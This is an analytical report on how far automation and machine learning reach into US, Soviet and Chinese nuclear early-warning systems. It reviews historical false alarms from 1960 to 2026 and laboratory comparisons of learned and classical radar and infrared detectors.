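PAVE PAWS, a pair of large radars in Massachusetts and California, was watching for submarine-launched missiles by 1980. These phased-array radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so they can follow many objects at once. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, credits them with "automatic detection, track initiation, and mission decisions" but doesn't explain "mission decisions". Since the radars also did space surveillance, the term probably meant sorting missiles from satellites, which is classification.

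Richard Cammarota's "Defensive Watch" (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 1985) describes a radar in Florida that sent a warning to NORAD when an object's measurements indicated a submarine-launched missile. Cobra Dane, a radar in the Aleutian Islands, ran a correlation check on each object it had verified and calculated an impact point if the object was a missile.

Marsh also writes that the southern radars used "pattern recognition of current space objects", with a full search involving a person as the backup. Because the radars already stored the orbits of thousands of satellites, the phrase probably meant checking whether an object was where a known satellite should be. Many people today would take it to mean machine learning, so drafters who put "pattern recognition" into a definition of AI might accidentally ban a satellite check from the 1980s.

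By 2011 the Air Force had turned three sites into Upgraded Early Warning Radars: Thule, Fylingdales and Beale in California. Clear and Cape Cod still had the earlier type. The upgraded radars keep the warning mission and also send missile tracks to the missile defence system, which uses them to aim interceptors, so a ban on learned tracking software at these sites would also restrict missile defence. According to the instruction Hayes quotes, the upgrades left the missile warning function unchanged, but that describes the mission, and the underlying code may have changed a lot.

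Computers also do less visible work between the sites. Each warning travels over a fast line and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a program deletes the copy that arrives second. A definition of AI that included every automated decision would cover this program, though it is not what people who worry about AI in nuclear systems usually have in mind.

### What the crews add

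Marsh lists the steps between a sensor and a command post:

1. An event triggers the sensor.
2. A satellite relays its signal to a ground station.
3. The computer there interprets the signal and analyses it.
4. The computer passes its analysis to the operator.
5. The computer generates a message to the command posts.
6. The command post checks that the site really sent the message.
7. The sensor keeps following the object and sends updates.

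Marsh writes that a person observes and evaluates the processed data at every step, and Hart and Goldwater make nearly the same claim. They were answering critics who feared that computers would start a war on their own, and they are convincing on that point because only people could order a response. But in Marsh's list, the operator comes in only after the computer has interpreted and analysed the signal, which is too late to notice a launch that the computer discarded.

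The 2011 instruction is more permissive about who releases a warning. It describes a case in which noise resembles a missile launch and "the sensor system and or operator" could generate and release a notification. It does require a person for the troops' network. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against accidental release but does little to catch a wrong judgement, so removing it may matter less than it seems, but it still reduces human checks as pressure rises.

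Operators on that network follow written release criteria. Under the instruction, a "false report" is one that does not meet the criteria or that describes an event that never happened. Failing to send a report that meets the criteria is a "mission failure". The harsher term for a missed launch fits a network built for speed. Because of the criteria, some of the human judgement added to the software consists of applying a rule that someone else wrote.

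At NORAD the work required more judgement. In Marsh's account, the Missile Warning Center called the sensor sites to ask whether an indication was valid. The Space Center checked the object against more than 4,000 already in orbit, the Solar Center reported on the sun, and the Intelligence Center added whatever else was known. The NORAD commander then decided whether the event threatened North America. The 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes gives the commander the same task.

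Crews also reported how sure they were. Cammarota writes that the PAVE PAWS operator added "his or her confidence in the validity of the report" to the radar's data, and Marsh writes that NORAD sent its own confidence assessments with the warning to national leaders. These accounts are 40 years old, and Hayes does not mention confidence reports in his analysis of the instruction. The division of labour seems to have lasted, though. Under a Space Operations Command directive (2022), warning units still pass sensor data to the warning centres and NORAD, which send threat assessments to the president and the Canadian prime minister.

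The crews dismissed most of what the software passed to them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences on harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 147 more on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that period went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. No event had ever led to the last stage, a missile attack conference with the president. Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in 1980. Marsh attributes such increases to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and a change in the criteria for holding a conference, not to worse equipment.

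Today's figures are secret, but the load has grown. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, compared with hundreds a day in recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Crews who must sort that many launches have a reason to want better software.

#### Dual phenomenology in practice

Waiting for a second kind of sensor depends on geography and time. Marsh estimates that BMEWS detects an intercontinental missile within 10 minutes of launch, which leaves at least 15 of its 25 to 30 minutes of flight. A submarine-launched missile takes only 9 to 12 minutes, and PAVE PAWS detects it 2 to 5 minutes after launch, which leaves 4 to 10 minutes after the radar confirms the satellite's report.

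Strategic Command grades each sensor type's coverage of a threat area by colour: green for at least 75%, yellow for 25% to just under 75%, and red for less. Satellites and radars can therefore both rate green even if only one of them would see a launch in part of the area. The instruction has a stricter standard for the troops' network, where two infrared satellites must see the whole area from different angles. This "stereo" view locates a missile better, but it isn't dual phenomenology, because something that looks like a rocket in infrared may fool both satellites.

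In 1980 the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts, so officers outside NORAD could compare the raw data with NORAD's version. All other radars sent their data only to NORAD, which passed its results to the other three posts. In an intercontinental attack, those three posts would therefore have seen the satellite data directly but relied on NORAD for confirmation from the BMEWS radars.

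A learned component could weaken dual phenomenology. If one network combined satellite and radar data into a single verdict, the officers would see one result instead of two, unless the system also showed the separate reports.

The manual fallbacks replace the links between computers but not the computers that detect missiles. If the data lines or the computers at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex fail, sensor crews read their reports over a voice circuit in a set format. Hayes thinks the "walkers" in the instruction are probably officers who go from console to console to collect and reconcile information.

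An office at Strategic Command controls the design and procedures of the whole warning system through formal review boards, and any new software would have to pass through it. This review makes casual changes difficult and would be a natural place to apply a rule. A fitted classifier would presumably need a new review whenever its developers retrained it.

### Where machine learning has entered

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green observe that nuclear operations had used rule-based systems for decades. They thought, reasonably at the time, that risk-averse military bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for this work, because attackers can fool a neural network with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data, and a network can learn something its designers did not intend.

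In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications. He said it would help process data, share information with allies and support decisions, while humans kept the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues conclude that the military is very likely already integrating advanced AI. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support for a claim about warning systems because those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the radars. Cotton's statement is better evidence, but only of what the military intends to do.

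Two earlier projects are closer to the warning chain. NORAD's Pathfinder uses machine learning to fuse data from more than 300 sensors. It grew out of air defence, which looks for aircraft and cruise missiles, so it is separate from the ballistic missile warning system, although the same command uses both. Northrop Grumman's track classifier for the Space Force would sit in the middle of the chain. Agahi describes it as under development in 2024, which doesn't show that crews now use it.

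In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited proposals for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with a deadline of 24 September. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software must combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports. The unit says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, follow emerging threats and keep their models of those threats up to date.

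Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. Data normally arrives at 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but bursts can reach five gigabytes, or roughly three to four hours of normal traffic. Bidders must show large gains over present systems in the speed and accuracy of detecting, characterising and attributing events. Attribution goes well beyond sorting tracks, since deciding who launched a missile is part of attack assessment.

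The software would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts who take part in each decision, for people who supervise and can step in, and for automated workflows. The unit also wants connections that let the engine drive other command-and-control software directly. Peck's article is about missile defence, where an automatic response might mean assigning an interceptor, and he does not link the project to nuclear command. But the project deals with missile warning data, and nothing in the requirements he reports would keep its alerts out of a nuclear warning centre.

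In 1985 the confidence attached to a PAVE PAWS report was an operator's opinion. The operator knew about the weather, recent maintenance and the state of the world, and an officer could phone to ask for reasons. A machine-learning classifier calculates its confidence score, and the result depends on its training examples. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events gives an alert a score of 99%, but only one such event in a million is actually an attack, the correct figure is about 0.01%. Developers can adjust for this if they know the true proportion, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks.

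Peck gives figures for delay and data volume but not for the false alarm rate, though the full specification may contain one. If it does not, the project reverses the usual order in classical radar engineering, where engineers fix the false alarm rate first.

He also mentions that Northrop Grumman is working with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, on AI for missile defence. Learned components for early warning might come from partnerships like these, since the upgraded radars already serve both purposes.

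### Russia and China

Far less detail is public about Russian and Chinese automation. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call the structure of NC3 opaque and say it varies greatly between countries. They describe Oko, the Soviet Union's system of warning satellites, as "partially automated" without saying which parts. In the false alarm of 1983, Oko reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the warning. Oko's computers must therefore at least have handled detection and produced the warning. This division of work was roughly the same as in the American system, with software finding the missiles and people assessing the attack, but the incident does not show whether Oko matched signatures, used a plain threshold or did something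 else.

American writing from the period is weak evidence about Soviet warning software. Marsh cites a 1983 threat by the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to adopt "automatic" retaliation if the United States put new missiles in Europe, and she concludes that quick launch was a leading aim of Soviet missile design. Such threats were partly meant to frighten the other side, and they concern launch rather than warning software. Marsh also rejects an earlier mathematical model that treated both countries' warning and launch systems as one connected machine. She does so because of checks in the American system, so her argument does not settle whether the model was right about the Soviet one.

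Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 system as much simpler, with little Cold War hardware to work around, which would let China adopt new technology quickly. Su and colleagues report that fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike may push states towards wider use of AI, and warn that states afraid of falling behind may move to launching on warning. These claims are about what might happen, and none identifies a learned component in a Chinese or Russian warning system.

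China and the United States also define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to the command-and-control system's software and applications, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure, from monitoring the situation to directing forces. American officials could therefore read a pledge about "AI in NC3" as covering an early-warning radar, while Chinese officials read it as leaving the radar out. Hayes similarly complains that the vocabulary of the Strategic Command instruction is largely unknown to America's adversaries and even to some allies. He would like nuclear states to exchange their warning procedures. That would be a good start, but procedures alone would not show which rules in the software people wrote and which ones a program fitted.

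### Automation step by step

The dates below are for American systems. A dash means that none of the accounts above describes a learned component for that step.

| Step | Automated since | Learned component known | Learned component sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1961 for radars, early 1970s for satellites | – | More accurate event detection (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) |
| Tracking | 1961 for paths from two radar fans; by 1985 for many objects at once | – | Tracking of emerging threats (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) |
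| Classification | 1961 for filtering out satellites; by 1980 for matching infrared signatures | Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks, in development in 2024 | Separating closely spaced objects (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) |
| Impact prediction | 1961 | – | – |
| Combining sensors | 1961 to 1963, as the radar sites joined NORAD's display | Pathfinder, in air defence | The "synthesis engine" (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) |
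| Attack assessment | People decide, with automatic alarm levels since 1960 | – | Attribution and confidence-scored alerts (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) |

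## What the false alarms show

Warning radars have set off false alarms since 1960. Nobody has identified a learned component in any of the nuclear false alarms on the public record, so those cases are evidence only about legacy automation. The evidence is better for the American alarms up to 1980, which are documented in declassified memos and two inquiries for Congress, than for the Soviet and Russian cases, which rest mostly on interviews given years later.

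### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, days after the Thule site in Greenland began operating, the moon rose through its radar beams and NORAD's alarm went to level five, the highest at the time. The radar had detected a real echo, but the software wrongly treated it as a possible missile.

The moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar pulse takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), a once-secret history written for the Pentagon, puts the radars' reach at some 3,000 miles. An echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. The engineers who wrote the computer's rule had not considered the moon. The computer probably matched the moon's late echo to a more recent pulse, which would have made the moon look like a much closer object.

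Ray and Wainstein et al. both report that officers at NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. In effect, the output of one piece of written software had revealed an error in another. Ray adds that 20 minutes passed between the echoes in the lower and upper beams.

Popular accounts of the alarm are more dramatic than the two declassified ones. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the warning a certainty of 99.9 percent, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of inbound missiles. Neither declassified account mentions a percentage, a number of missiles or any movement of bombers. Official historians may have had reasons to tell the story calmly, but they worked from the records, so their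 version is probably closer to what happened.

The next false alarms at the BMEWS sites came from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Engineers fixed both problems without changing the software, by fitting the vehicles with suppression kits and moving the generators into screened rooms.

### A falling rocket body

The false alarm that bears most directly on classification is one of the least known. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that a West Coast radar had indicated "with high confidence" a missile launch from a submarine, with impact expected 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered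 how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He thought the duty officer should technically have called in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers considered calling them but held off.

In their Senate report a year later, Hart and Goldwater identified the object as a rocket body in low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. The radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had generated a false launch and impact report from it, and the high confidence was wrong too. The senators don't give the radar's actual rule, but if it tested whether an object's path met the Earth's surface, a satellite about to fall would pass or nearly pass. A sensible written rule can therefore give the wrong answer in such a case.

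*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes a related alarm. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States. The missiles were real, and only the predicted impact area was misleading. GAO expected false launch reports to happen again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

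### A simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's new computers, and the simulation got into the live warning display by a route that nobody could explain, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Many retellings, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, incorrectly say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

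The alarm began at 10:50 a.m. Washington time, which casts doubt on another popular story, that an assistant woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with news of 2,200 missiles and that he was a minute away from calling Carter when the all-clear came. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats this story, and the National Security Archive accepted it in 2012 based on a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. The story may have merged this alarm with another alert, perhaps the one in October.

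Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how the error was caught, in a report that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received warning data directly from some of the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed contradictions. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, a conference of the command posts judged the attack spurious. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board.

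Even the official account for allies, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO, wrongly attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive cites, found that there had been no such alert.

No detection or classification rule failed in this case, because the software was processing invented data. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that a review board had worked for four months and could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility.

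### Twos in place of zeros

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while staff called NORAD, where nobody had seen any missiles. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched missiles. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault.

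Hart and Goldwater's report attributes the error to a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for other command posts. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit changed some of those zeros to 2s at random, so a field could read 002 or 200. The computers that analysed sensor data were working properly.

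Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts had different numbers. Some procedures continued anyway. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same crews would have recognised a real attack if it had begun during this confusion.

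Most accounts blame a 46-cent chip, but the evidence is a little weaker than they suggest. In a July 1980 memo, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again. The National Security Archive, which published the memo, notes that this seems to conflict with the Senate report, according to which NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June. Perhaps only later attempts failed. Four organisations examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as a cause, and the Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires.

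GAO put more weight on the system's design than on the faulty chip. NORAD's software had too few checks on outgoing warnings, and nobody at NORAD could see what its computers were sending to the other posts. Engineers added a display of the outgoing messages and a program that compared each message with its source. They also stopped using the warning format for line checks. Any of these changes would also have helped if a different chip had failed.

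The two inquiries disagree about how serious the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and a GAO witness later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because the other side could notice bombers starting their engines, and that could be enough to cause a crisis even if the United States was not close to launching.

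### Oko and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He explained in later interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also recalled that the computer had rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

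The failure here was in detection. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up, and sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later arranged to cross-check such signals with a satellite in a different orbit. The detection rule was presumably written by hand, given the system's age, but no official Soviet inquiry is public.

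Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it, although popular accounts often call him "the man who saved the world", as if he had been deciding whether to launch. If he had reported the attack as real, Soviet leaders would still have had to make that decision, and the radars would still have detected no missiles. His judgement removed one step towards disaster, but nobody can know whether the other safeguards would have prevented a launch.

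The Norwegian case involved a real rocket, which scientists launched from Andøya in northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar picked it up, and its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After some minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard.

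The radar had detected and tracked the rocket correctly, and mistaking it for a missile was understandable. The worst failure was administrative, because Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The evidence that Yeltsin was minutes away from retaliation, as some retellings claim, is thin because it relies heavily on his own remark.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

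People caught the mistake in every nuclear case, but not in Iraq in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is not part of nuclear early warning, but its computer similarly tracks objects, classifies them by written rules and leaves its crew very little time.

On 23 March a Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery had no link to the wider air picture. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army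 had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements with enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. A rule that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have made about four such mistakes in the war. The board considered the system too automatic for those conditions and wanted operators to have more control over it.

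A nuclear warning system has a far more lopsided ratio, since it has detected thousands of harmless launches and no attack. The Tornado inquiry also weakens a common argument for written rules, which is that people can inspect them. Anyone with access could have read the criteria before the war and asked whether a friendly aircraft might meet them, but being able to read a rule does not ensure that anyone checks it.

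### A false report about a Chinese ship

The one recent case with a learned system involved intelligence analysis, not sensor data processing. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning an operation against the ship.

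Other outlets retold CNN's account. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the operation. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the plan was to intercept and board the ship. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, connects the incident to Special Operations Command Pacific and notes that CNN relied on four sources familiar with it. No inquiry has been published, so the account rests on those four people. A headline in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the report as almost starting a war, which may overstate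 the effect of boarding one ship.

In June 1980, random 2s on a warning display looked wrong to trained officers almost at once. A chatbot, by contrast, writes fluent prose whether or not its claims are true, so a false report looks much like a true one. The planners seem to have had far more time than a warning crew would, and they still came close to acting on the false report.

### Could investigators trace a learned component's mistake?

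Legacy automation produced all the famous false alarms, so a rule that treated it as safe because it is old would be a mistake. The case for treating learned components differently has to rest on something else. The record only partly supports the usual argument, which is that legacy automation is traceable, so people could find and repair the fault when it failed.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Did anyone establish the cause? | What changed |
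|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Written rule | Yes | A filter for the moon's echoes |
| Rocket body, 1979 | Written rule, probably for classification | Yes | A newer radar replaced Mount Hebo |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Link between test and live systems | Only in part | Separate test facility |
| False missile counts, 1980 | Chip in the message equipment | Probably | Message checks and a new format |
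| Oko, 1983 | Detection, probably by a written rule | Yes, though the inquiry is secret | Cross-check with another satellite |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Notice that did not reach the crews | Yes | Revised notification procedures |
| Tornado, 2003 | Written classification rule and missing safeguards | Yes | Review of the classification criteria |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot's output and the analyst's use of it | Not in public | Not public |

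After the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, engineers made the system safer without being certain what had gone wrong. They put a barrier where the error had passed through, and they could do the same around a learned component. If a neural network misclassified the moon as a missile, engineers could identify the moon from the time and direction of the echoes, then block those echoes before they reached the network. Faults in chips, cables and test procedures would affect either kind of software, so these two alarms are little help in deciding where to draw the line.

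If someone recorded the input, a neural network's error might even be easier to reproduce than the 1980 failure, because the suspect chip did not fail again when tested.

The difference between legacy automation and machine learning appears when the fault is in the decision rule, as it was with the Tornado. The board could read the criteria, see that they were too broad and say which missiles they should have covered. With a fitted classifier, investigators would know that it had classified the Tornado as a missile, but they would have no written condition to narrow. They could still change the inputs one at a time and see where the classification changed. If the classifier used five inputs, such as speed and altitude, testing every combination of 20 values for each would take 3.2 million runs, which a computer can do quickly. With 100 inputs, nobody could test more than a tiny share of the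 20^100 combinations.

Traceability therefore depends on how many inputs a component uses as well as on whether it is learned. Northrop Grumman's track classifier, if it really uses only a handful of features, might be almost as easy to investigate as Patriot's written criteria. The Defense Innovation Unit's proposed synthesis engine, with its many kinds of input, would be much harder to investigate, as would a chatbot. An investigator with the analyst's chat logs could see the question and the answer but probably not why the model produced a false claim about the cargo.

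After a false alarm, someone who narrows a written criterion can also list which real missiles the new version would miss. Developers who retrain a classifier have no such list, so they must validate the whole component again.

All of this helps only after an alarm is over. During the alarms, crews relied on separate sensor data, their sense of what an attack would look like, and sometimes a few extra minutes. A learned component that merged the separate data or produced more plausible errors would weaken those defences, even if engineers could explain it well a year later.

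### A small and selected sample

A handful of old cases proves very little about how often things go wrong. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that faulty computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, and before June 1980 nobody kept records of it. The public did not learn of an alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Later American alarms are mostly secret, and Russia and China have published almost nothing.

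The sample is also too small to show that people reliably catch errors. People caught all seven of the nuclear alarms above, counting the two in June 1980 as one. If each alarm had the same chance p of getting past them, the probability of catching all seven would be (1 − p)^7. That stays above 5% until p reaches about 35%, so the record is compatible with quite unreliable crews. The record also has survivorship bias, since an alarm that nobody caught might have ended in nuclear war. Sagan argues that the same errors could have gone much worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials who blamed a cheap chip avoided harder questions about the system's design.

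No case involves a missed attack, because there has been no attack to detect. The main reason to want a learned detector is that it might miss fewer real missiles than written rules would, and the record cannot show whether that is true.

The small numbers weaken the traceability argument less, because it depends on how particular faults arose and what engineers could do about them. But selection affects it too, because inquiries that find a cause are easier to publish and retell than those that do not. The table therefore probably makes legacy automation look more traceable than it was.

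## Controlled tests of learned detectors and of operators

The record of false alarms contains no missed attack, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector misses one. In a laboratory, engineers know which signals contain a target and can count how many a learned detector and a classical one each miss. Researchers can also deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. The public tests use ships, simulated echoes, infrared images and students instead of real warning software and crews, so their results apply only partly to nuclear early warning.

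### Infrared images from unfamiliar sources

An infrared warning satellite looks for a small bright spot against a cluttered background. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, compared ways of finding such spots in single images from three public collections. In their main test, they trained each of 16 published neural networks on two collections and tested it on the third, so every test image came from a source new to the network. They also ran six classical methods, which need no training and use image-processing rules such as comparing each point with its surroundings.

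| Test collection | Targets found, classical | False alarms per million pixels, classical | Targets found, networks | False alarms per million pixels, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST (427 images) | 83–91% | 20–194 | 93–97% | 7–26 |
| NUDT-SIRST (1,327 images) | 59–78% | 77–480 | 72–82% | 38–106 |
| IRSTD-1K (1,000 images) | 62–82% | 54–625 | 79–88% | 74–163 |

The networks were better on the whole, even on unfamiliar images. The fairest comparison is between methods that find the same share of targets. On IRSTD-1K, a classical filter from 2016 and a network from 2025 both found 79%, but the network wrongly flagged 81 pixels per million and the filter 136. Even the network's rate is far too high for nuclear warning, since it means about five wrongly flagged pixels per 256-by-256 image.

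Less varied training data could reverse the result. When Fu and colleagues trained a 2021 network on only the 427 images of NUAA-SIRST, it found 75% of the targets in IRSTD-1K with 158 false alarms per million pixels, worse than the 2016 filter on both counts. After training on two collections, the same network found 83% with 117 false alarms and outperformed the filter. The filter's results did not change, because it does not learn from examples.

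Fu and colleagues also looked for what differs between the collections. They split the images into waves, as a Fourier transform does, and found that the strength of the waves was similar across collections but their alignment varied. A network they built to tolerate changes in alignment found 87% to 90% of the targets in IRSTD-1K, depending on the version, with about 40 false alarms per million pixels. They were promoting their own network and had little reason to tune the old filters, so the gap between the two approaches may be somewhat smaller than it looks. A warning satellite also sees a rocket rise over many seconds, which gives both kinds of software more information than a single image.

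### Radar tests with mixed results

The radar evidence is less favourable to neural networks. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* tested a network and a classical method on simulated echoes from up to 119 targets at once. The classical method compared the received signal with the transmitted pulse and then applied cell averaging. The network took in the whole signal and marked the positions of targets directly. One version of the network was trained on about 206,000 simulated signals of a single type. The other was trained on about 919,000, including some with a slightly altered pulse, no target or misleading pulses.

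The test signals were noisier than any in training, and the echoes had different strengths. The table gives the share of targets each method found.

| Test signals | Classical method | Network, narrow training data | Network, richer training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Strong echoes | 17.1% | 22.4% | 27.8% |
| Weak echoes | 12.2% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Altered pulse | 3.6% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

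All the rates are low because the author chose a very hard setting. The weak echoes matter most for early warning, since a small warhead far from the radar returns little power. On these, the classical method clearly outperformed even the network with richer data. Cell averaging adjusts its threshold to the surrounding signal, while the network had trained only on stronger echoes.

The comparison is not quite fair to the network, though, because its fixed threshold gave about one false alarm in 100,000 tests, compared with about one in 900 for the classical method. With a lower threshold, the network would have found more targets, including weak ones. The paper doesn't give detection rates at equal false alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the network would have matched the classical method.

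*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) sets the false alarm rate at one in 100 and uses real sea clutter from two recordings made off South Africa. Its network is trained only on clutter, which it learns to compress and reproduce. Any signal it reproduces badly counts as a possible target. The approach is attractive for early warning, which has plenty of clutter data but no attacks to train on.

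The best classical detector beat the network on raw data for targets with almost no speed towards or away from the radar, where sea echoes (clutter) are strongest. The network did better at most other speeds. The researchers also merged the two detectors' scores by working out how unusual each would be in pure clutter, combining the results and setting a new threshold from clutter recordings. After they used neighbouring data to even out the clutter, the merged detector performed best on slow targets. In one recording it could find a target whose echo was roughly 20% to 37% weaker than the classical detector needed.

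A ban on learned components would remove the merged detector, which works best, and leave only its classical half in service. A rule that required a classical detector to run alongside the network would keep most of the benefit. But the merged threshold comes from recordings, so an engineer cannot derive the detector's false alarm rate, even though half of it is classical. All of these results are for a false alarm rate 10,000 times higher than one in a million, so none of them shows which method would be better in the range that warning radars need.

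### Confident and wrong

A detector's confidence is a poor indicator of whether conditions have changed. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, taken hourly over three days in November 2022. Each recording lasts about a minute and contains ships, buoys or simulated targets. The researchers trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70.

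The researchers asked whether an operator could tell how well a detector was working without knowing the right answers. The simplest estimate uses the detector's average confidence, so 90% confidence implies a 10% error rate. In the changed conditions, this estimate missed the true error rate by an average of 32 percentage points, with mild and severe failures weighted equally. It was worst when the detector was failing badly, because confidence stayed high on wrong answers. The "confidence-scored alerts" that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would therefore be least informative during severe failures, when crews would need them most.

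Zang and colleagues propose a better way to estimate a detector's error rate, by comparing its outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in the training data. The more the outputs differ from that mix, the higher the estimated error. Their best version was off by about two percentage points.

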